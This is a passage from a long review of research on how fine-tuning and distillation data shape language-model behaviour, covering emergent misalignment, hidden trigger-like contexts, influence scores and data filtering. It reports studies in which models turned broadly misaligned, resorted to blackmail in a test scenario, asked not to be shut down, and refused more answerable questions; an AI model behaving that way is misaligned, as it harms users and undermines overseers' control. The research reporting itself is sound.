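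$$3\sqrt{\tfrac18+\tfrac18}=1.5\text{ points}.$$

Changing one property at a time would take 11 runs, including one on the original data, and each estimate would have a standard error of 4.2 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points would take eight runs of each version, or 88 in total.

Using fewer runs has a drawback, which is easiest to see in a smaller design with three properties and four runs. Suppose we measure how often the model agrees with a user's false claim. The rate is 50% when the training answers both have a warm tone and praise the user, and 30% otherwise. The third property, emoji, has no effect.

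| Run | Warm tone | Praise | Emoji | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 30% |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 30% |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The two runs with emoji average 40% and the two without average 30%, so emoji seem to add 10 points. This effect appears because the design includes emoji exactly when tone and praise are both present or both absent. The main effect of emoji is therefore confounded with the interaction between tone and praise, meaning these four runs can't separate the two. Ten properties have 45 pairwise interactions, and a standard 16-run design confounds each main effect with two to four of them.

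This is acceptable for screening, when the aim is to pick two or three properties out of ten for a closer look and the interactions are expected to be small. Any property that looks important then needs a follow-up experiment. One option is to run another 16 versions with every "yes" and "no" swapped. Together, the 32 runs separate the main effects from all the pairwise interactions, although some interactions remain confounded with each other. The 16-run design is a poor choice when the hypothesis is about a combination of properties, which is common with language because what one part of a text implies often depends on another part.

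The design also assumes that the experimenter can change each property separately. But cutting the caveats from an answer to make it less cautious also makes it shorter and more confident. Measuring length and tone after the rewriting would at least reveal these unintended changes.

### The same code for a different purpose

Emergent misalignment is a well-known case of a combination that matters. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and others discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to answer Python tasks with code containing security flaws, which the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The resulting models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers 20% of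 the time, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

The original experiment had two control datasets. One kept the users' requests but paired them with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second control has the same training targets as the original dataset, so the insecure code can't cause the misalignment by itself. The effect depends on pairing insecure code with a request that doesn't explain it.

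Betley and others suggested that implied intent explains the difference. An assistant that hides a flaw in a user's program is probably malicious, while one that supplies a flawed example to a teacher is just being helpful. Owain Evans, who worked on both studies, argued in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be very strange, and the model's original training text would contain few like it. A generally bad character also fits the fine-tuning data and was more likely before fine-tuning. Evans added that researchers don't have a full explanation.

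Adding any text to the request might have had the same effect as stating a harmless purpose. *Inoculation Prompting* tested a similar possibility by adding various instructions to the insecure-code data during training. An instruction stating that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error reduced the later misalignment. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not, so the content of the added text matters.

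A prompt that gives a harmful purpose can also work. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed most of the misalignment when the experimenters included it in training and left it out of the test. As with the Spanish answers in capitals, the successful prompts probably work by making the training answers less surprising. The contrast between the original and educational datasets therefore shows that the model's generalisation depends on how the prompt explains the answer, but not that the model judged the teacher's assistant to be innocent.

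Dubiński and colleagues found further evidence against that reading when they repeated the educational experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 seven times on the educational data and seven times on the secure code. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. This gave 5,600 answers per dataset, from which they excluded incoherent ones and, in some tests, those containing code. With the usual wording, both groups of models were misaligned close to 0% of the time. When the questions were wrapped in a message about preparing materials for a class, the models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. The models had apparently learned some misalignment from the educational data, but it was tied to prompts that resembled the training requests. The result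 may not apply to other models, since the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

A data change can thus appear harmless if the behaviour test leaves out the context in which its effect appears. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Fish and poison always occurred together in the training data, and the model had learned to connect bad behaviour with the sea.

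Harmless answers can also carry an implied signal. In *Inoculation Prompting*, models became misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after fine-tuning on popular ones. Sometimes the signal comes only from the answers as a group. Evans's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers about tastes and personal history that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt used the same formatting instruction as the 90 questions, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Changing the properties of one answer would reveal little about such a dataset.

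### Rewriting answers instead of reweighting them

The insecure-code controls changed a whole dataset. A developer would usually prefer to change only a few examples, and influence scores are one way to choose them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether it is better to reweight the chosen examples or replace their answers.

They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instructions with answers. For each model, they used EK-FAC to estimate how much each example raised or lowered the probability of 300 suitable abstentions, such as declining to say when AI will take over the world. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each group making up 2.5% of the data.

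One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer declines because she is fictional. A low-scoring one asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and its answer compares them anyway. Luo and colleagues made four kinds of change to each group, and to random groups of the same size:

- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight in training;
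- replacing each answer with a stock abstention, drawn from a pool of 80;
- replacing each answer with a stock line of agreement, drawn from a pool of 20.

They retrained from the same starting model after each change and presented the examples in the same order.

If the influence scores were accurate, doubling the weight of high-scoring examples or deleting low-scoring ones should have made abstention more common. But the effects were small and inconsistent, often no better than for random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights or selecting half or twice as many examples didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the chosen answers as abstentions worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after this rewriting.

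| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | High-scoring examples rewritten | Low-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Choosing examples by influence beat choosing them at random in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with agreement reduced abstention, again by more than making the same change to random examples. Rewriting more examples generally produced larger effects in both directions.

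The models didn't become much better at telling which questions to answer, though. Their overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain stayed within 1.5 points of the original in every case, because additional refusals of answerable questions roughly cancelled out the additional correct abstentions. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 71% when high-scoring examples were rewritten, and to 68% when low-scoring ones were. Still, abstentions increased most on the kinds of unanswerable question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute the scores, so the models weren't simply refusing more often regardless of the question.

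Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B, using scores and stock answers suited to that behaviour. Trained on the original data, the model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist such requests. The table shows its scores after each change.

| Change to the examples | High-scoring | Low-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
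| Deleted | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Answers rewritten as agreement | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Doubling the weight of high-scoring examples lowered the score and doubling the weight of low-scoring ones raised it, the opposite of what was expected. The experimenters used only one order of the data, so differences of two or three points may be noise. Rewriting the answers as agreement had a clear effect, but rewriting random examples produced about half of it. On the harmful requests in another test, WildJailbreak, this change lowered the score from 79.2% to 33.4% with high-scoring examples, almost the same as the 34.6% with random ones, and to 47.1% with low-scoring ones. Choosing examples by influence did help when the new answers were refusals, which raised the WildJailbreak score to 88.0% with high-scoring examples and 79.5% with random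 ones.

The success of rewriting doesn't show that the influence scores are accurate, because it tests a different claim. Luo and colleagues ranked the examples by the scores of their original answers, and deletion tests those scores directly. The predicted effect of rewriting also depends on the score of the new answer, which wasn't in the training data when they made the ranking. Large effects from rewriting and weak ones from deletion suggest that the new answers cause most of the change.

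Several of their results support this explanation. Rewriting answers as abstentions raised abstention at both ends of the ranking, though the original answers supposedly had opposite effects. For OLMo2-1B, ranking by the size of the score and ignoring its sign worked about as well as the signed ranking. When they recalculated the scores with the new answers in place, the scores of the low-scoring examples changed from negative to positive. Both ends of the ranking contained many instructions related to unanswerable questions. The scores therefore seem useful for finding instructions where a new answer will have a large effect, even if they don't correctly predict the effect of the old one.

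That is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it is weaker evidence about where the original model's behaviour came from. If deleting 1,600 examples barely affects abstention, the original behaviour probably didn't depend on those examples alone, even if rewriting their answers changes the model a lot. Luo and colleagues likewise warn against treating rewriting as a test of the score's prediction.

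The stock answers also make it unclear which property of the new text mattered. Replacing a detailed answer with one line of abstention changes its content, length, tone and format together. The control with random examples shows that the choice of instruction made a difference, but it can't separate these properties. One stock agreement is "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" with nothing after it, so a model trained on it may learn to sound willing without learning to help. A factorial experiment could compare, for example, short and long abstentions, or polite and blunt ones.

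### Swapping the preferred answer

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It therefore trains the model on every difference between the two answers, including differences that the people who built the dataset never noticed.

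There are two simple ways to change such a pair. Filtering removes it, and swapping exchanges the accepted and rejected answers. The DPO loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the accepted answer and away from the rejected one. At the start of training $m=0$, and the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of $\tfrac12$. Filtering reduces this push to zero and swapping reverses it, so to a first approximation, swapping a pair should have twice the effect of filtering it.

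Goodfire compared the two in its study of OLMo 2 7B, the model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distractor, such as a word limit. Goodfire ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched the model's internal representation of the bad behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire then changed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, retrained, and tested the models on 120 harmful requests with distractors.

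Filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the same number of pairs at random did. Swapping reduced it by 78%. The first-order argument predicts a larger difference, but swapping could not have doubled the effect of filtering because a reduction can't exceed 100%. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test, and both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

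Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. Reading the pairs supports that conclusion, but the size of the reduction adds little support, because training a model to prefer refusals in thousands of cases would probably make it refuse more often even if the original labels had been correct. Like Luo's rewritten answers, the swap adds a new lesson as well as removing an old one, and the new lesson covers more than refusing. GPT-4o had rated several answers to each prompt, and the dataset's builders had accepted the highest-rated one. Swapping therefore teaches the model to prefer the lower-rated answer in every respect, which may be why it got worse at mathematics.

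A cruder change had an even larger effect. Twenty language models had written the answers, and dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four of them reduced harmful answers by 84%. This was the best result from the four ways Goodfire tried of choosing which models to drop. The change also probably removed far more data. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, dropping four would have removed about 37% of the pairs.

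*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the company, tried to predict, before any training, what a model would learn from preference data. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify concepts that were more active in accepted answers than in rejected ones. They then compared these predictions with how a model's answers changed after DPO on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed across the dataset as a whole, and 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt.

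Their theory treats the reward for an answer as a sum of separate terms, one for each concept. A factorial design without interactions makes the same assumption, which requires the concepts to be independent. To see what happens when they aren't, Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one of five formatting habits at a time: bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. They used several methods, including filtering individual tokens and subtracting a penalty from the reward. Most versions also reduced habits they weren't aimed at. For instance, a detector trained to find one habit often responded to decorated text in general. Detectors based on the autoencoder's narrower features were more selective but had less effect overall.

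The behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to remove. After training on Dolci, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and it invented links when asked for help with sensitive subjects. It also became more willing to write certain unpleasant fan fiction and better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. Bhalla and colleagues reported results from their best method for each behaviour. All four behaviours became less common on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, and the model still invented links more often than before DPO.

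Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the methods into Silico, its platform for developing models. The company's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, invites readers to sign up for early access and quotes the 90% figure but not the 58%. It does acknowledge that the methods did not completely remove the invented links or the flattery about physics, and it proposes rewriting the training data as a possible next step.

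## When a behaviour is spread across the training set

Goodfire's attempts to train a model without invented links and flattery only partly worked. In 2026, Rosser and Lee had even less success removing seven everyday chatbot habits. They found the fine-tuning examples most responsible for each habit, deleted them and trained again. For most of the habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random.

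### Seven habits and four ways to trace them

Rosser and Lee used OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, OLMo 3 is mid-trained on 100 billion tokens that include a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They took the model at the end of this stage and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the dataset used for the published model. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

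The seven habits were using bold type and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing risky requests while steering the user elsewhere. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions for each habit and had a language model grade the answers. They then ranked the training examples in four ways:

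- A language-model judge read each example and rated how strongly it might encourage the habit.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, scored each example by its resemblance to answers written to display the habit.
- An activation method checked whether fine-tuning had changed the model's internal activity on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the habit.
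- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence from gradients.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained from the same mid-trained model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Refusals became clearly rarer. The other six habits mostly declined no more than they did under random removal, especially at the 10% level. After 2,500 examples were removed, the model told users no less often that their feelings are valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50, contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern".

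The probe did seem to succeed with ethical frameworks, but the model from that run also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit, so the fine-tuning had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant. If Rosser and Lee had measured only the habit they were trying to remove, they could easily have mistaken a bad run for a successful one.

They also trained some models only on coding problems and others only on reasoning and science problems. Six of the seven habits appeared anyway, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker than after the full fine-tuning. Refusal, the seventh, did not increase. Refusals came back when they mixed the coding data with the examples ranked highest for refusal. The evidence that particular examples teach refusal is fairly strong, because removing them weakened the habit and adding them to unrelated data produced it.

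Bold type was even simpler to test, because a pair of asterisks marks it in the training text. Rosser and Lee deleted all these asterisks and trained the model again. The share of its answers containing bold type did not fall.

### A mixture with known bad data

These results could simply mean that the four methods are bad at finding the responsible examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

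| How the examples were chosen | Risky-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The control rules out a general failure of the procedure, because it shows that the judge and the probe can find the examples behind a behaviour and that retraining without those examples can eliminate it. The control gives much less support to EK-FAC. Rosser and Lee collected 800 answers per model, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error. EK-FAC also removed more of the bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, a difference that may be partly seed noise.

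This test was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data was bad, all of it concerned one topic, and a reader can recognise risky financial advice. The judge and the probe pick out examples that resemble the behaviour, so they could still miss a cause that looks nothing like it. But the coding-only models showed most of the habits after training on data with hardly any examples on the relevant subjects, so the habits cannot have needed a small set of obvious examples that the rankings missed.

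### A spread-out signal or an existing persona

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through a faint signal spread over nearly all the examples. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already be able to play one or more assistant personas, meaning characters whose traits tend to occur together, and fine-tuning elicits a persona without teaching each trait separately. In that case, coding problems with helpful answers would bring out the whole character, including its way of discussing politics.

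Comparing targeted with random removal cannot distinguish between these explanations. If each of the 25,000 examples adds equally to a habit, removing any quarter of them weakens the habit by a quarter. If instead any 5,000 examples are enough to elicit the persona, removing a quarter has no effect, and the habit disappears only when fewer than 5,000 remain. In both cases, removing a carefully chosen quarter has the same effect as removing a random one. The coding-only result also fits both explanations, so the better evidence comes from the model before fine-tuning.

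The mid-trained model gave a usable answer, in the role of an assistant, 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the small fine-tuning run. Much of the apparent difference in habits could therefore reflect how often the model acted as an assistant. When Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay,", the mid-trained model's habits came closer to the fine-tuned model's, and some gaps disappeared. Sizeable gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three habits that were weak or absent after coding-only training.

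The model could also have learned such a persona from its mid-training data, which included Tulu 3, an earlier collection of assistant examples that the fine-tuning dataset partly reuses. When Rosser and Lee started from the version before mid-training, they needed four times as much fine-tuning to get a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. The persona explanation predicts both changes. However, the models with weaker habits were often worse assistants overall, so part of the improvement may have come from damage to the model.

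Validating feelings fits the persona explanation less well. In another test, both models continued answers that had been cut off just before a habit appeared. The mid-trained model also showed most of the habits, but the results suggested that fine-tuning had actually taught validating feelings and refusal. Filtering removed refusal. It failed to remove validating feelings, as expected if many examples each carried a little of the signal. Rosser and Lee favour the persona explanation for most of the habits but consider it unconfirmed. The two explanations are compatible, since almost every example could contain a slight cue about which persona to adopt.

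### Deleting examples and replacing their answers

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from June 2026, describes a way to test the influence of the answers without deleting anything. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) The researchers trained an untuned version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's dataset and varied which model had written the answers. Training on another model's answers is a form of distillation, in which the model that writes the answers is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student.

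When the student was trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained instead on the dataset's original answers to the same prompts, so the starting model and the prompts alone can't explain them. This counts against the idea that pretraining had already fixed the traits, though the answers might still determine which of several personas the student adopts.

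The researchers then looked for the answers that caused each behaviour. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to only these prompts eliminated the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, replacing its answers to 540 role-play prompts eliminated the blackmail, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. An experimenter who only deleted examples would have concluded that these prompts didn't matter.

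*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) largely reproduced the blackmail result with open models. A student model that blackmailed in 5% of test runs did so in 26% after training on answers by Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play from the set of 20,000 left the rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but using answers by a model that rarely blackmails cut the rate to 9%.

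According to Google DeepMind, deleting examples leaves a gap, which related behaviour in the remaining examples fills. A replacement answer shows the student what to do instead. It is still unclear whether the remaining examples do this by suggesting a persona or because some contain milder versions of the trait.

The same difference probably explains why rewriting answers changed how often models abstained in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, while deleting asterisks failed to reduce bold type. Luo's replacements were complete answers that openly displayed the new behaviour. Deleting asterisks leaves the headings, lists and the rest of the assistant's manner in place. If bold type comes with a persona, the edited answers can still elicit that persona. Those answers also lack bold type, but this is weak evidence against the habit because assistants use bold type only some of the time.

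The behaviour measure may also have missed a smaller effect. It counted answers that contained any bold type, so a model that used half as much in every answer would have scored the same. Measuring the amount of bold type would detect this. An experimenter could test the persona explanation by comparing the effect of deleting only the asterisks with the effect of rewriting the answers as plain paragraphs.

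### Traits that no document shows

The original answers to the role-play prompts were visibly connected with blackmail. In other cases of distillation, a student acquires a trait even though hardly any training examples are related to it. Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model that often makes false claims about politically sensitive events. A classifier found that only 4 of the 20,000 examples were related to China. A student trained without them still denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%.

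One possible explanation is that the student comes to identify as its teacher and imitates what it knows about that model. Conmy tested this with Gemma 3, which often expresses distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A student trained on its answers expressed more distress than one trained on Llama's, even after Conmy filtered out every answer in which a judge detected negative emotion. He then removed all answers that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying as Gemma, but its answers were just as negative. This refutes the explanation based on the model's name, but the student could still have picked up a more general character from the answers' style.

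Another possibility is subliminal learning, which Anthropic described in 2025. In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them also came to prefer owls. The effect rarely occurs when teacher and student start from different base models. Conmy deliberately chose students from different model families than the teacher, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain his results.

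A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on a heavily censored Chinese model's finance answers. The students became better at financial reasoning and no more censored. The study comes from CTGT, a company that develops such models, and covers only finance. But in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) found that students of a model that rationalises its choices learned to rationalise too. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed.

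In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to identify a hidden trait from the data. They used datasets from an earlier experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a teacher model answered ordinary prompts while instructed to favour either Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Student models trained on the answers came to favour the same subject, even though filters had removed the explicit references to it.

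The new method, GradDiff, does not need to be given the subject. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, lists the themes it found: US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. Each theme is related to the correct subject, but none identifies it. A developer who saw only "US politics", for example, would not know that the student had acquired a liking for Reagan. The themes also show that the filtered answers, at least when taken together, still contained recognisable traces of the trait.

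Rosser and colleagues then tested which training answers mattered by replacing 1% of them with clean versions. Before this, students mentioned the subject in 63% of their test answers. The best method, SwapMagic, lowered this to 31%, and MAGIC, the exact derivative developed by Ilyas and Engstrom, lowered it to 37%. A language-model judge lowered it only to 54%, compared with 61% after random replacement. A few training answers therefore contributed far more than most. The judge had been the best method for finding risky financial advice, which is obvious to a reader, but it was much less useful when the important answers looked ordinary.

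These results come from Phantom Transfer, where, by Barlark's account, Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of data changes are easier than usual to estimate. Their preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed. No one has yet shown that such methods could explain the habits that Rosser and Lee could not filter out.

Training data can carry a hidden signal even without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained new models on the same lists but left chosen numbers out of the loss. This changed which animal the models named, although nobody had put a preference into the data. The numbers that worked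 best differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same model. The effect therefore depends on how the particular network responds to the numbers, and a person reading the lists would find nothing to explain it. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the effect occurs.

### Image generators with parts that can be switched off

If many examples support the same output, removing any one of them may change nothing. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied how often this happens in diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They wanted to know how a generated image would have looked if the training data had lacked one source. A source could be a single image, all the photos of one person or all the works of one artist.

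To avoid retraining for every source, they built models from components that can be switched off. Each component is a separate diffusion model trained on part of the data, and the full model averages their predictions. Suppose there are four components and each source goes to a different pair of them. Switching off the pair that saw a given source removes all of its influence. Every other source went to a different pair, so at least one of the remaining components has seen it. Four components allow six different pairs and can therefore handle six sources. With 22 components, of which each source goes to 11, there are

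$$\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432$$

possible combinations, enough for a different one for every image in a large dataset.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 such models on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated image, they removed every source in turn, regenerated the image from the same random noise, and recorded the largest change any removal caused. This largest change shrank steadily as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. The pattern held whether they measured change in pixels or with a network that compares what images depict.

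Switching off components also discards some of what the model learned from other sources, so it isn't quite the same as retraining. To check that this hadn't produced the result, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models at a small scale, nearly all with one image missing. The effect of a missing image again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. That could simply be because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so they also divided a dataset of handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed a whole group each time. The largest change still shrank as the number of images rose from 256 to 8,192.

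In the larger models, a training image's resemblance to the output was a poor guide to its influence. One model, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated an image whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the image largely unchanged. In a simpler model that produced only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 images stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed.

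Dai and Gifford call such an image unattributable, which is accurate if attribution means finding one source whose removal would have changed the image. The image may still depend on a group of sources, because redundant sources can have a large effect together even if none has an effect alone.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), contains an example of such a group effect. They treated all the images of one kind, such as every handwritten 7, as a single source. Removing that source generally made the model produce fewer images of that kind. The 96 groups in the later study could not reveal this sort of dependence because their members were chosen at random. A better test would remove all the training images that share a particular feature with the generated one.

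The 2026 paper accepts that attribution to groups may still be possible and suggests redundancy in the data as the likely cause of the decay. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the university's article about the study, overstates the result in saying that the connection between an image and the training data "has disappeared". The experiments support that only for connections to single sources, and even some of those remain, since large image generators occasionally produce near-copies of a training image, at a rate of around one in a million. The experiments covered only diffusion models, and whether single-source effects fade the same way in language models is an open question.

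## What has been traced about reasoning in language models

Influence estimates suggest that much of what language models write depends little on any single source, as was true of most of the images that Dai and Gifford studied. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores of the most influential training passages for eight answers, using a model with 52 billion parameters. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the answer about 2.7 times as probable. No passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1.

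An answer that draws on many passages could come from either recall or reasoning. Passages that state the answer suggest recall, and passages that work through similar problems suggest reasoning. An influence estimate alone is the weakest evidence on this question. It is more convincing if unlearning, which makes the model forget the high-scoring text, damages the ability in question. The strongest evidence comes from training models on deliberately altered data.

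### Larger models and more abstract influences

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One question said that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and asked for the total. For the smallest model, an influential passage came from a lawsuit about the clips on an elevator. For the largest, the most influential passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of the average number of friends in a small group. Similarly, when the task was to complete a Python search program, the influential text for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, which the program used as variable names. The largest model's list included the same search method written in Java.

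These examples make the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers skipped some higher-ranked passages to show more interesting ones. Readers they hired to judge the top passages for seven questions found most of the passages relevant.

For the 52-billion-parameter model's request not to be shut down, the passages with the highest influence scores were largely science fiction about lifelike machines, along with a story about a man close to death in a desert. None concerned complex plans. Grosse and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the model was imitating characters rather than working out that survival would serve its goals. The evidence is weak because a general ability to plan could come from many passages, none of which would stand out.

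A sentence's influence on a model depended heavily on its word order. The researchers measured how strongly various invented sentences would influence the completion "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, to no more than that of a sentence with the name but not the office. Order had a similar effect in translation. Putting the Mandarin first in a passage of English sentences and their Mandarin translations cut the passage's influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

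Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network's lower layers represent words it has already read, while its upper layers represent words it is about to predict. Training on a sentence in one order would then update the wrong layers for the other order. If so, the model stores "the president was Pfaff" as a one-way association and would need a further step to reverse it. However, these results are estimates made without retraining the model, and a full training run might still connect the two directions.

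Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the scores performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame the familiar problems with the Hessian and with convergence, but also a more basic problem: a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. The retraining experiments by Dai and by Yu show that the scores can still find text that matters, but the scores failed for most of the chatbot habits that Rosser and Lee studied. A conclusion about reasoning therefore needs its own check.

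### Worked methods in the pretraining data

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning with recall directly. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones each. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as $(7-4)\times 7$, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations. Scoring the whole pretraining set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers used EK-FAC to score a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

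If a model has learned a method for finding slopes, documents that teach the method should help with every slope question, whatever the numbers. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question did predict its influence on others of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. When the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. Part of the correlation seemed to come from the way the answers laid out their steps rather than from a shared method.

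The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for its answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The top documents for slope questions often contained the method instead. The top 100 included code or equations for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

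The lack of answers among the top-ranked documents is informative only if the sample contained those answers. For arithmetic, it often did. A search of part of the sample found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, the search found only three such steps in total, so the answers to those questions may not have been in the sample at all.

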